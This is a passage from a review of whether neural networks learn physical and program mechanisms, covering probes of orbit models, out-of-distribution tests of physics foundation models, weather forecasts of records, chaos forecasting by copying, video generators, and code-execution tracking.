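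This explanation is incomplete. If the star's mass is fixed, the force on a given planet depends only on its distance from the star, so the fine-tuning data should have made distance more useful, not less. The small number of labels may have mattered more. Vafa and colleagues labelled 1% of the points on eight trajectories, and a network with 109 million parameters can fit so few values in many ways. The single star mass also cannot explain their five false laws, which came from separate fine-tuning on 9,000 systems with a wide range of star masses.

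### How much a correlation of 0.91 shows

A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.83. Liu and colleagues found an R² close to this, 0.9, in their long-context network and said that the network partially represented the force. By their standard, Internò and colleagues' probe results would fit a Keplerian network at least as well as a Newtonian one.

A high correlation also does not show that a network has learned the inverse-square law. If distances are spread evenly between 1 and 10, a force that falls as 1/r has a correlation of 0.96 with one that falls as 1/r². A network that had learned the wrong law could therefore score higher than 0.91.

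Internò and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probe's error in reading how a physical quantity changes over a step. The limit gets smaller as the network predicts better, and it is larger for quantities that depend on the state in a strongly curved way. It applies to any sufficiently accurate network of the type they consider, whether the network computes forces or fits ellipses. Within their theory, the probe's success follows from good prediction, so it can't show which of the two the network is doing. They also didn't test the probe on an untrained network, the baseline that Li and colleagues used for Othello.

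They ran symbolic regression on the probe's estimates and reported that it recovered Newton's law. The best formula was 0.1/r² plus a sine term, which they treat as residual noise. It contained the expected dependence on distance, but their list also includes two simpler candidates with no 1/r² term. One of these was

F ≈ 1/(1/r + 1.16),

which increases with distance, whereas gravity decreases. The search produced seven candidates in all, and a score that balances accuracy against length selected the best. The result is closer to Newton's law than any of Vafa and colleagues' five formulas, but it does not establish that the network had found the law.

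### A failed model that fine-tuning concealed

The same group tested networks that predict the next state of simulated gases. They used a probe to try to read the gas's total internal energy (its heat energy) from each network. For turbulent gas cooling by radiation, the probe's readings from the best network had a correlation of 0.83 with the true energy under new cooling rates. Symbolic regression gave an energy of 1.48 times the pressure, close to the correct factor of 1.5.

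However, the pressure was one of the network's inputs, and the energy here is 1.5 times the pressure summed over the grid, so the result mainly shows that the network preserved an input. Internò and colleagues compared their probe with a linear one on the raw inputs, which had a correlation of only 0.32. But that probe received the whole grid as one long list, while the probe on the network applied the same weights at every grid point and summed the results. On the raw inputs, that simpler form would have recovered the energy exactly from the pressure.

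Their second simulation, of the outer layers of a red supergiant star, was harder because the energy was not a simple multiple of one input. For the network that predicted the star most accurately, the probe's estimates of the energy were off by 18.2% on average. However, better prediction did not always come with better energy estimates. One network had about half the prediction error of another, 0.05 compared with 0.09, but its probe was off by 95.1%, compared with 25.6% for the other network.

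The third simulation, an exploding star, is their strongest evidence against fine-tuning as a test. None of the networks predicted the explosion well, and the linear probe found almost nothing, with an average error of 140% and a correlation of about 0.2. After full fine-tuning, the error fell to 18.3% and the correlation rose to 0.71. The network had learned to estimate the energy from the new labels, but anyone who saw only the fine-tuned result would have concluded that the original network had already learned the physics.

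Fine-tuning can therefore make a model appear to have learned either less or more from its original training than it did. One useful control is to fine-tune an untrained network on the same labels. If it does equally well, the original training doesn't explain the performance. Vafa and colleagues included this comparison for the lattice and Othello. Internò and colleagues' orbit results challenge only the fine-tuning on forces, not the main inductive bias test, which used 100 small datasets.

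| Test | What it measures | How it can miss a mechanism | How it can wrongly suggest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a new quantity | How easily the network learns the quantity | Retraining may erase what the network knew | The network may learn the quantity from the new labels |
| Linear probe on a fixed network | Whether a weighted sum of activations gives the quantity | The network may represent it in a non-linear form | The quantity may follow from the inputs, or the network may not use it |
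| Symbolic regression | Whether a short formula fits a set of estimates | Errors in the estimates may mislead the search | Several formulas may fit, including the one the researcher expects |
| Editing the activations | Whether the output depends on the quantity | Other copies of the information may compensate | The edit may create activations that never occur in normal use |

The results for orbits are compatible because a network can contain an approximate value of the force and still not use it when learning a new task from a few examples. The probe results are more relevant to extracting physics from a trained network, while the fine-tuning results are more relevant to adapting the network to new problems.

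### Whether networks use what a probe reads

Vafa and colleagues had apparently not published a reply to either response by October 2026. Later papers still cite their finding. *MultiEcho* (2026), which proposes experiments on learned world models, says the finding shows that orbit models fail to apply Newtonian mechanics. It separately describes Internò and colleagues' method for finding formulas.

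Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, have since tested whether networks use the energy that probes can read from their activations. They found the direction in a network's activations that best tracked the energy, replaced its value with the value from another state, and ran the network for one step. They then measured the correlation between the change in the output and the difference in energy between the two states. A correlation near 1 means the network uses this direction, and one near 0 means it does not.

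In a network that predicted a pendulum's next state, a probe recovered the energy with an R² of 1.00, but the edit had no systematic effect, with a correlation of −0.01. The same activations contained usable information about energy, because when the researchers used them to predict the pendulum's widest swing, which depends directly on its energy, the correlation was 0.97. For a planet under an inverse-square force, the probe's R² was 0.80 and the edit's correlation with the next state was −0.02.

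This objection is easier to make about energy than about force. These networks received the full state, and a pendulum's next position and velocity can be predicted from the current ones without calculating energy, whereas force determines how the velocity changes. Liao and Cao also point out that their edit changes only one direction, so a network that stores several copies of a quantity may appear to use it less than it does. Still, in one comparison, every probe had an R² of 1.00 and so could not distinguish the networks, but the measure of use closely tracked their accuracy outside the training distribution.

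Similar edits have worked in other models. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), transformers predicted sequences produced by interacting agents, and linear probes could read each agent's beliefs. When researchers inserted the beliefs from a different sequence, the network predicted that sequence's next token almost as well as it normally predicted the next token of its own input sequence. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), pushing the activations of video-generating models in the direction that a probe associated with rightward motion often made a ball roll right instead of left.

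An older paper, *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024), examined a system closer to orbits. The researchers studied transformers that predicted the motion of a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. They set four criteria for claiming that a transformer uses a particular method, two based on correlations and two on causal evidence. They concluded that the networks used a known numerical method, which multiplies the current state by a matrix to get the next one.

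A comparable test of an orbit network would change the force in its activations and check whether the planet's predicted path bends by the right amount. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues report such a test, so it is unknown whether the force their probes read affects the predicted orbits.

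## How learned physical forecasters do outside their training range

Besides looking inside a forecaster, researchers can judge it by running it under conditions that its training data left out and comparing its forecasts with what happens. They have tested networks that forecast fluids and waves, the weather, chaotic systems and video this way. The tests change very different things, from the time between two frames to the strength of a hurricane, so failing one does not mean the same as failing another.

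### Eight equations under 25 conditions

Physics foundation models are networks trained on simulations of many equations, so that researchers can adapt one network to a new problem instead of starting again. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five designs: DPOT, GPhyT, MORPH, MPP and Poseidon. For each design, they compared a network trained from scratch with three fine-tuned pretrained networks of different sizes. They simulated eight systems, including spreading populations, pattern-forming chemical reactions, turbulent flows and waves. Each network received five frames of a simulation and predicted the next ten, then five more beyond the length of its training forecasts.

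Chu and colleagues varied the starting state and the time between frames. In the wave simulations, for example, the starting state had between one and five bumps. To vary the time step, they ran each simulation in small steps and kept every frame, every second frame, and so on up to every fifth. Training covered only three combinations: two bumps with every second frame, three bumps with every third, and four bumps with every fourth. The tests covered all 25 combinations. With three training mixtures and five forecast lengths, this gave 60,000 measurements.

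Changing the time between frames does not change the wave equation. In the simulations, a wave moves 0.64 grid cells in one small step, so waves moved 1.28, 1.92 or 2.56 cells between frames in training, and 0.64 or 3.2 cells in the tests outside that range. A network that had learned the wave equation could work out the time step from its five input frames and continue the sequence correctly, but one that had only learned how frames change at the three training intervals could not.

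The errors below are averages for the evenly divided training mixture. A network that predicted zero everywhere would have an error of 1.

| Test conditions | Average error | Average ratio to the error in familiar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar combinations | 0.225 | 1.00 |
| New combinations within the training range | 0.282 | 2.57 |
| Starting states outside the range | 0.287 | 2.55 |
| Time steps outside the range | 0.428 | 4.75 |
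| Both outside the range | 0.419 | 4.75 |

Unfamiliar time steps raised error the most. In the hardest conditions, errors averaged 7 to 8 times their level under familiar conditions, and about 9 times for waves. Starting states outside the training range raised error about as much as new combinations of familiar conditions did, and for some systems simpler starting states reduced it.

The ratios make many of these failures look larger than they are. An error of 0.428 is only 1.9 times 0.225, but the average ratio is 4.75 because a network that is nearly perfect in familiar conditions gets a high ratio from a small error. For Fisher–KPP, the equation for spreading populations, the median familiar error was 0.011, so an eightfold rise would bring it to only 0.09, well below the average familiar error across all systems. At the other extreme, one version of MORPH had an error of 1.33 on waves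 in familiar conditions, which is worse than predicting nothing.

The time-step failures also do not prove that the networks failed to learn the equations, because they may instead have had trouble working out the time step. Chu and colleagues leave it to later work to determine whether such networks can recognize the conditions from a few frames.

Accuracy on the first predicted frame was a poor predictor of how fast errors grew. DPOT had the lowest average error on that frame, 0.019, but its error over ten frames was 4.3 times as large. Poseidon's error started at 0.072 and grew only 2.1-fold, while MORPH's grew 9.1-fold. Across all 160 pairs of network and equation, the correlation between first-frame error and later error growth was 0.04.

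### Storms stronger than any in training

Researchers can test a weather model outside its training range by removing some past weather from its training data. Sun and colleagues did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024), training separate versions of the weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. The others lacked Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones everywhere, only in the North Atlantic, or only in the western Pacific. The researchers tested the versions on the Category 5 cyclones of 2018 to 2023.

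All the versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so the usual global score would not have revealed the failure on the strongest storms. This is expected, because the score is a weighted average and cyclones contribute little to it. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cyclones of all strengths cover about 0.5% of the points in global climate simulations. If a model's error at those points were ten times its error elsewhere, the global average would rise by less than 5%.

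Sun and colleagues call it promising that some skill carried over from other oceans, and this shows that what the model learns about strong cyclones isn't specific to one region. But that model's training data still included storms of that strength. It was not extrapolating from weaker storms to stronger ones, which a model with the right dynamics should be able to do.

### Record-breaking weather

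A local record is a milder test of novelty than a class of storm missing from the training data, because it may have close precedents elsewhere. Records are also far more common, which makes them easier to study. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares learned models with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. HRES solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. The comparison covered thousands of record hot, cold and windy events, according to *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026).

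The learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi predicted too few record-breaking events and underestimated how extreme they were. The more the weather exceeded the old record, the larger their errors became. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that such models have a structural limit on how far they can extrapolate.

Two groups have since disputed this reading. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison was not like for like, because the learned models each gave a single forecast and were trained to minimize squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes.

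Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34, 38, 41 or 43 °C, and that the record is 40. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the average, 39, which is below the record. It is 2 degrees too low if the temperature reaches 41 and 4 degrees too low if it reaches 43. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, as Zhang and colleagues found, even though this forecast is based on the exact probabilities and involves no failure to extrapolate.

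HRES is a single simulated run, not an average, so it can predict 43. The Centre's physics-based ensemble is a set of runs whose spread gives the probability of each outcome. Wessel and colleagues found that on days with record heat, HRES was hotter than the ensemble's average more than 80% of the time. A forecast that tends to be hotter than average will look good if researchers score only the days that turned out to be hottest.

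Comparing ensembles avoids the problem because every system then gives probabilities. Wessel and colleagues tested two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. They defined records by the highest values from 1979 to 2017, and also included the physics-based ensemble after a standard statistical correction.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every run | Improvement in record probabilities, 3 days ahead |
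|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | baseline |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The correction adds no physics, yet it eliminated most of the physics-based ensemble's missed records. Much of that ensemble's weakness therefore came from its runs being too similar to each other. The learned ensembles still gave better probabilities.

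In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared four learned ensembles with the same physics-based one, also for 2022. They used records from 1979 to 2021 and a score that penalizes false alarms as well as missed records. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, they scored only 2% to 10% better for heat and 9% to 17% better for cold. For wind two days ahead, three of the four scored 16% to 19% better, but the smallest, GenCast-mini, scored 29% worse.

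They then raised the threshold from the record itself to values far beyond it, measured in standard deviations of the yearly extremes at each place. At two standard deviations past the heat record, the learned ensembles' advantage at two days grew to between 55% and 62%. This gain came mainly from fewer false alarms, as the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat more than eight times too often. Only 28 cases in the whole year were that hot, and on those cases the errors of WeatherNext 2 were 18% larger than those of the physics-based ensemble.

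The evidence for cold is better. In the 203 cases where temperatures actually fell at least two standard deviations below the record, the tail error of WeatherNext 2 was about half that of the physics-based ensemble (0.38 degrees compared with 0.74).

### Which record of the past counts as the truth

No complete measurement of the atmosphere exists, so forecasters check their models against a reconstruction that combines observations with a physical simulation. Most learned models train on a reconstruction called ERA5. Another reconstruction is the set of starting states that HRES uses for its forecasts.

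Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated part of Zhang and colleagues' comparison on weather from 2020. When scored against ERA5, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES on hot and cold records two days ahead. When scored against the HRES starting states, HRES had the smallest errors. Each kind of model did better against its own reference data, so these results are weak evidence about which kind extrapolates better in temperature. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records against either reference.

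Learned models also underestimate strong winds in cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues tested learned ensembles on 178 storms with winds of at least 64 knots, the threshold for a hurricane. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. But FGN and GenCast, another learned ensemble, predicted peak winds that were too weak at short and intermediate lead times. The physics-based ensemble's peak winds stayed within 10% of the reference.

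The learned models may underestimate the strongest cyclone winds partly because they learned their training data faithfully. ERA5 itself underestimates these winds, and by more than either model does. Both models trained on ERA5 first and then on the more realistic HRES starting states, but the second stage did not remove the underestimate.

Chalumeau and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned how wind and pressure vary together, since stronger storms have lower pressure at the center. Both models matched the reference once differences in overall strength were accounted for. The match is more surprising for FGN, because its training scores each variable at each location separately and so never directly rewards getting the relationship right. This is some evidence that models that learn to predict accurately also learn part of the mechanism.

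Cyclones with unusual paths can be as hard for learned models to forecast as unusually strong ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Pangu-Weather gives a single forecast, and it is unclear whether newer ensemble models share this weakness.

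None of the ensemble studies settles how the models handle events that have no precedent anywhere. Some of the local records may not have been new to the models. Wessel and colleagues defined "records" by the weather up to 2017, but the archived WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022 come from a version trained on data up to 2021. If they used the same version, some of their "records" had already occurred in its training data. Sun and colleagues' finding that a model failed on storms missing from its training data for every ocean still stands, but only for an older model that gives single forecasts. Physics World reports that Zhang and colleagues are now testing probabilistic models as well.

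### Forecasting chaos by copying

Weather models specialize in one system, while time-series foundation models aim to forecast any sequence of numbers from its recent past, without further training. Some of them do surprisingly well on chaotic systems they have never seen. In *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) found a much simpler method that does as well or better, so this success doesn't show that the models infer the dynamics from the input.

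Their method finds the earlier stretch of the series that most closely resembles the last few values, then copies whatever came next as its forecast. For example, suppose the series is 2, 5, 9, 4, 2, 5, 8 and the method matches on the last two values, 5 and 8. The closest earlier pair is 5 and 9, which was followed by 4, 2, 5, 8, so the forecast is those four numbers, repeated indefinitely. The method has no parameters to train and contains no equation.

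Zhang and Gilpin compared copying with six trained models on 135 simulated chaotic systems. Each method received 512 values of one variable and had to predict the next 300. That is a long forecast, about ten times the period over which a small error grows by a factor of 2.7. Copying had the lowest average error and best reproduced the share of time that each system spends in different regions. It needed about a millionth of the computation used by Chronos, the best of the transformers.

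A copied forecast eventually repeats itself exactly, which a chaotic system never does, but over a finite run it can still match the system's long-run statistics. A good score within one attractor therefore does not show that a model has learned the system's dynamics, though the statistics that Göring and colleagues use can still help detect when a model has missed an attractor.

Copying also explains why forecasts improve with longer inputs, since searching more of the past turns up a closer match. For a system whose attractor has dimension d, Zhang and Gilpin expect the distance to the best match to shrink as 1/L^(1/d), where L is the length of the input. Halving that distance takes 4 times as much input on a two-dimensional attractor and 32 times as much on a five-dimensional one. Their simulations roughly follow this rule. Earlier researchers had found that language models' forecasts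 improve similarly with longer inputs. Copying could produce that improvement, so it need not mean that the models were working out an equation.

On other data the contest was closer. These are the average errors 50 steps ahead:

| Data | Copying | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Swirling flow behind an obstacle (simulated) | 0.403 | 0.382 (Moirai) |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | 0.684 (Moirai) |
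| Coupled electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 (Chronos) |
| Coupled oscillators (simulated) | 0.004 | 0.004 (Moirai) |

Zhang and Gilpin suggest that a model which cannot beat copying has arguably failed to learn the physics. That is a reasonable standard, but a model that fails it is not necessarily copying. Chronos often copied, whereas TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt tended to drift towards the average of the series.

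Some models can also do more than copy their input. Chronos beat copying when the input was short, apparently because it also continues local trends. DynaMix, a newer model trained specifically on chaotic systems, matched the long-run behavior of the swirling flow better than copying did. Copying must fail if a system drifts to new values or passes a tipping point, because a copy contains only values from the input. Zhang and Gilpin propose testing models on such cases, or on whether they can infer a quantity that the input does not show. Trede and colleagues' networks predicted chaos from recordings of a system at rest, which copying could not do.

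### Moving shapes

The clearest early test of whether video models can discover physical laws from video alone is *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built a simulator in which geometric shapes move in two dimensions under laws simple enough to check exactly, such as inertia and the conservation of energy. Because the simulator could produce unlimited video, they could increase the data and model size as they liked.

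"How Far Is Video Generation from World Model: A Physical Law Perspective" tested video models in three situations. The models generalized perfectly to new videos that resembled the training videos. On videos that combined familiar elements in new ways, they improved with scale. They failed when conditions fell outside the training range, and increasing scale did not fix this.

Kang and colleagues found that a model given an unfamiliar case imitated the most similar training example. Color counted most towards similarity, then size, then velocity, then shape. By this ranking, a model trained only on fast red balls and slow blue ones would tend to treat a slow red ball as a fast one. A model that had learned the law of inertia would ignore color, which does not affect how a ball moves.

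A newer experiment suggests that generative models do somewhat more than imitate the nearest training example. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), researchers trained diffusion models, the kind behind most image and video generators, to draw circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, then tested them on radii of 1 to 4 and 21 to 30. The models were accurate only slightly beyond the training range, but at every new radius except 1, their circles were closer to the requested size than the nearest training example was. The task involves no motion, so it is only indirect evidence about Kang and colleagues' explanation.

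### Real scenes and current video generators

Commercial video generators train on far more varied material, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what is in it. Outside researchers can therefore test whether a generator gets the physics right, but they can seldom tell whether a scene was unlike those in its training data.

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, the best-known test. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes it as 396 real scenes of solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism, each filmed from three angles. A model receives the start of a scene and generates the rest. The score compares where and when things move in the generated and real videos, allowing for natural differences between repeated recordings of the same event.

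All the video generators in the original Physics-IQ study scored poorly, including the first version of OpenAI's Sora. How realistic a video looked had little to do with how accurate its physics was. Those systems are now old. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) lists newer models whose developers report scores on the benchmark, as well as methods designed to raise those scores. It also corrects faults in the prompts and in the measurement of motion, so scores from before and after the correction may not be comparable.

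More recent generators still do worse on physics than on appearance. *Physics Question Scene Graph* checks videos with automatically generated questions about what they should show. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), two commercial generators from 2025 got these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Generator | Right objects | Right actions | Right physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
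| Veo 3 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Both did much better than the two open models in the comparison. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current generators have learned regularities consistent with physics, such as that things usually fall, but do not enforce physical laws. This is a fair description of the results, but it does not fully answer whether the models have learned the laws, because a network can approximate a law without any mechanism that enforces it.

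### Larger models and pretraining

Larger models do better in most of these tests, but not reliably, and they improve most in familiar conditions. In Chu and colleagues' benchmark, the largest pretrained network was the best of the three sizes for 23 of the 40 combinations of network design and equation, but larger networks did worse than the smallest in 25% of comparisons. When the time step was outside the training range, the smallest networks' error was on average 4.2 times their error in familiar conditions, and the largest networks' was 6.3 times. Much of that difference arises because larger networks are more accurate in familiar conditions, so it does not mean that their forecasts elsewhere were worse.

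Pretraining on many equations should help if physical laws share patterns that a network can reuse. Among networks of equal size, however, it increased the error for 15 of the 40 pairs. Poseidon's error fell by 38% for slowly fading turbulence but almost tripled for the spreading populations. On average, pretraining made the error 2.3% worse, although it did no harm in most pairs. A few large failures can dominate that average, since an error can fall by at most 100% but can rise without limit. The patterns learned in pretraining seem to have helped with some kinds of physics and hurt with others.

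### More data, and data of the right kind

When Chu and colleagues also varied the training data, giving more weight to complex conditions than to simple ones lowered the average error everywhere. It fell from 0.240 to 0.224 in familiar conditions and from 0.436 to 0.424 for unfamiliar time steps. They conclude that more complex data is not enough for reliable generalization. But all three training mixtures contained the same three combinations in different proportions, and none added a missing time step. The experiment therefore shows the limits of rebalancing the data, but it didn't test wider coverage.

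Learned forecasters did better when researchers widened the training data. Weather models trained on strong cyclones in one ocean kept some skill at forecasting them in another, and Göring and colleagues' networks learned both basins of attraction once they had data from both. In each case, however, the researchers already knew which data were missing.

Training data for unprecedented weather would have to come from simulation. KIT (2026), Zhang's university, lists simulated extremes among the proposed remedies, and Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, show one way to make them. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They searched for small changes to its starting conditions that would turn it towards the coast, as Hurricane Sandy turned in 2012. The resulting storm followed a track like Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They found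 similar storms for four other hurricanes and suggest using them as training data, but whether this would improve a learned model's forecasts of real storms of that kind remains to be tested. The usefulness of such data is also limited by the simulator's accuracy.

### Built-in structure

The apparent failure of weather models on record heat and cold shrank, without new physics, when researchers compared probabilistic forecasts instead of single-value ones. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that their study does not isolate the benefit of probabilistic training, because the models also differed in data and design.

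The results for wind are more mixed. Three of the four learned ensembles beat the physics-based one on record winds, but two of those three lost that advantage in long-range forecasts of winds far beyond the record. The physics-based ensemble also came closer to the peak winds in the cyclones of 2025. The equations in physics-based models apply to a storm of any strength, even an unprecedented one. But the physics-based ensemble missed heat records, which shows that the right equations do not guarantee the best forecast. KIT also lists hybrid models, which combine learned parts with physical equations, among the remedies. None of the four learned ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested is a hybrid, so their results do not show whether hybrids would fix the problem with wind.

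A weaker assumption can be enough when the rules are simple. *ViDecide* (2026) trained video models to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution. In one puzzle, Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Training used at most three boxes, and the test used four or five. Another puzzle involved drawing paths on boards of up to 8 × 8 squares in training and 9 × 9 in the test. Models that generated all the frames together solved almost none of the larger puzzles. Models that generated one frame at a time, each based on the frames before it, solved 32% to 51%, and further training on their own videos raised this to 38% to 74%.

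Models that generated several frames at a time did better than models that generated the whole video at once, though both trained on the same puzzles. The better models had the direction of time built in, so they had to learn a rule that leads from one frame to the next, and such a rule also works on a larger board. They kept part of their advantage on new layouts. On a block-stacking task with an unfamiliar arrangement, they solved 36% of the puzzles, compared with 14% for the whole-video models.

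## Whether code models track what programs do when run

Models that forecast physical systems train on recordings and videos that show how a system's state changes over time. Source code contains the instructions but not the values that variables take as the program runs. A model could therefore learn to write plausible code without learning to track what the code does when run.

Following a program means updating its state one instruction at a time. Take three lines of Python: `a = 4`, then `b = a + 3`, then `a = b * 2`.

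| After line | a | b | Next line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | no value yet | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 14 | 7 | none |

Line 3 changes `a` but leaves `b` at 7, because Python runs `b = a + 3` once and does not update `b` when `a` later changes. A model that only has to output the final `a` could double the first number and add 6, which gives 14 without computing `b`. A correct output is therefore weaker evidence that a model tracks the program's execution than a correct state is.

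### A robot on a grid

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) looked for states that a model had never seen in training. They used a reduced version of Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles. Its five instructions move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. There are no loops, branches or variables, so each instruction produces exactly one new state.

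The training text contained 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions. Five pairs of grids preceded each program, showing the robot's world before and after the program ran, but never in between. A transformer with 350 million parameters learned to predict the next token of this text. Given five new pairs of grids, it had to write a program that turned the first grid of each pair into the second. At the end of training, 92.4% of its programs did so.

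As the model wrote a program, Jin and Rinard recorded its activations after each instruction and computed the robot's true state at that point. They trained probes on these activations to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle, then averaged the three accuracies.

For the first half of training, the model's programs were repetitive and only about 10% were correct. The probes' scores from this period mean little. At one point the model wrote nine pick-up-marker instructions whatever the grids showed, so the robot never moved and was easy to track. The scores were lowest in the third quarter of training, when the programs became more varied. The scores then rose as the share of correct programs went from 25% to over 90%. Over the second half of training, the scores and the share of correct programs were closely correlated, with an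 R² between 0.82 and 0.90 depending on the probe.

The probes might still have computed the robot's states themselves. If the activations contained only a list of the instructions so far, a probe trained on the correct states could learn to execute that list. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the instructions meant. They kept the programs and activations the same, recomputed the robot's states under the new meanings, and trained new probes to read those states. A probe that executes the instructions itself should learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones.

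| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five meanings reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with false meanings, which supports the view that the activations contain some of the real state. The drop from swapping left and right should be small, as it is, because without obstacles the swapped robot follows a mirror image of the real path, so a probe could read the real state and reflect it. The gap between real and false meanings also widened as the model got better at writing correct programs.

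The larger drop from reassigning all five meanings is harder to interpret, because a probe working from a bare list of instructions would also have more to compute. Normally, the two marker instructions change neither the robot's position nor its direction, but under the reassigned meanings every instruction turns or moves the robot. The control therefore shows that the probes did not do all the computation themselves, but not how much of the 82.3% came from the model.

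Jin and Rinard also report that the activations contain information about the states that later instructions will produce, but the evidence is thin. Two instructions ahead, the best probe was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a baseline that assumed the state would not change. One instruction ahead, the probe did worse than the baseline, although the baseline, unlike the probe, was given the true current state.

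The language and the model were small, and a model that tracks a robot for ten instructions may not track a program with loops and dozens of variables. Jin and Rinard also did not test whether the model used the state to choose its next instruction, which would have required editing the model's activations, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT.

### Following a variable through a program

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did change the activations of their model, a transformer with 37.8 million parameters trained on 450,000 programs that consist only of assignments. A program might contain `m = 6`, `t = m` and `c = t`, mixed with irrelevant lines, and end with a query for the value of `c`, which is 6. Finding the answer takes up to four steps, depending on the program.

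The model's accuracy first stalled at 56%, while it mostly answered with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This heuristic worked fairly well because the program generator tended to put the number at the start of a long chain near the top. With more training, accuracy rose above 99.9%, regardless of where the answer was or how many steps it took.

To find out how the network tracked values, Wu and colleagues made a copy of each program with a different starting number. They ran the network on the original program but replaced its activations at chosen points with those from the copy. If the network output the copy's number, the inserted activations must have carried that value. In many programs, the value moved along the chain of variables from layer to layer, as it would if the network were following the assignments.

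The network still used the old heuristic when the answer was on the first line and took more than one step to reach: an early layer copied the number directly to the end of the program. The network had built its general method on top of this heuristic and used the general method where the heuristic failed. As with Othello-GPT, finding a heuristic in a model does not rule out a general method.

### Right answers without stepping through

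A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot give each step of a 1,000-step loop its own layer in one pass. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied how transformers can still get the right answer. An automaton is a system with a finite number of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and input.

Parity is a simple example. The state is a single bit that starts at 0 and flips whenever the input is 1. On the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, it becomes 1, 1, 0, 1. A program would update the bit four times, but a model could instead count the ones, which gives 3, and check whether the count is odd. Order does not affect the count, so one transformer layer can add all the inputs at once and then determine whether the total is odd or even.

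Liu and colleagues call this a shortcut because it needs far fewer layers than there are steps. It can be exactly right, unlike the shortcut of recognizing a hospital instead of pneumonia. They prove that a transformer can represent a shortcut for every automaton, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The transformer combines the effects of neighboring steps in pairs, then combines those pairs, and so on, so 1,024 steps take ten rounds. For many automata, including parity, a fixed number of layers is enough for any number of steps. Others, such as one that keeps shuffling five items, need more layers as the number of steps grows, unless a widely held conjecture about computational complexity is false.

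Ordinary training also produced good solutions. On sequences of 100 inputs, the best networks were more than 99% accurate for each of 19 automata. They had trained on at most a million sequences, far too few for them to have memorized every possible one.

The parity networks failed when the proportion of ones changed. In training, each input was equally likely to be 0 or 1. With 100 such inputs, the number of ones is between 35 and 65 in 99.8% of sequences, and the chance of 80 or more is less than one in a billion. If a network counts the ones first, its last stage was never trained to classify 80 as odd or even, whereas flipping a bit at each 1 would work equally well for any count.

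Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell on counts that were rare in training, as this explanation predicts, though they do not claim to have fully identified what the networks compute. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. Here even a correct method fails, although the rules stay the same, because it uses a quantity that the real system does not have and the training data do not cover.

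The remedy was to make the network write down the state after each input and give more weight to recent text when reading it back. The network then had to apply the rule only once to get each new state. Networks trained this way kept perfect accuracy in both tests. Current language models can also write out intermediate steps before answering, so their results depend heavily on whether they do.

### Predicting the output of short programs

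*CRUXEval* (2024) is the standard test of whether large models can follow code. It contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. In its main task, a model reads a function and an input and predicts the output. When it appeared, the best open models were right 44% of the time.

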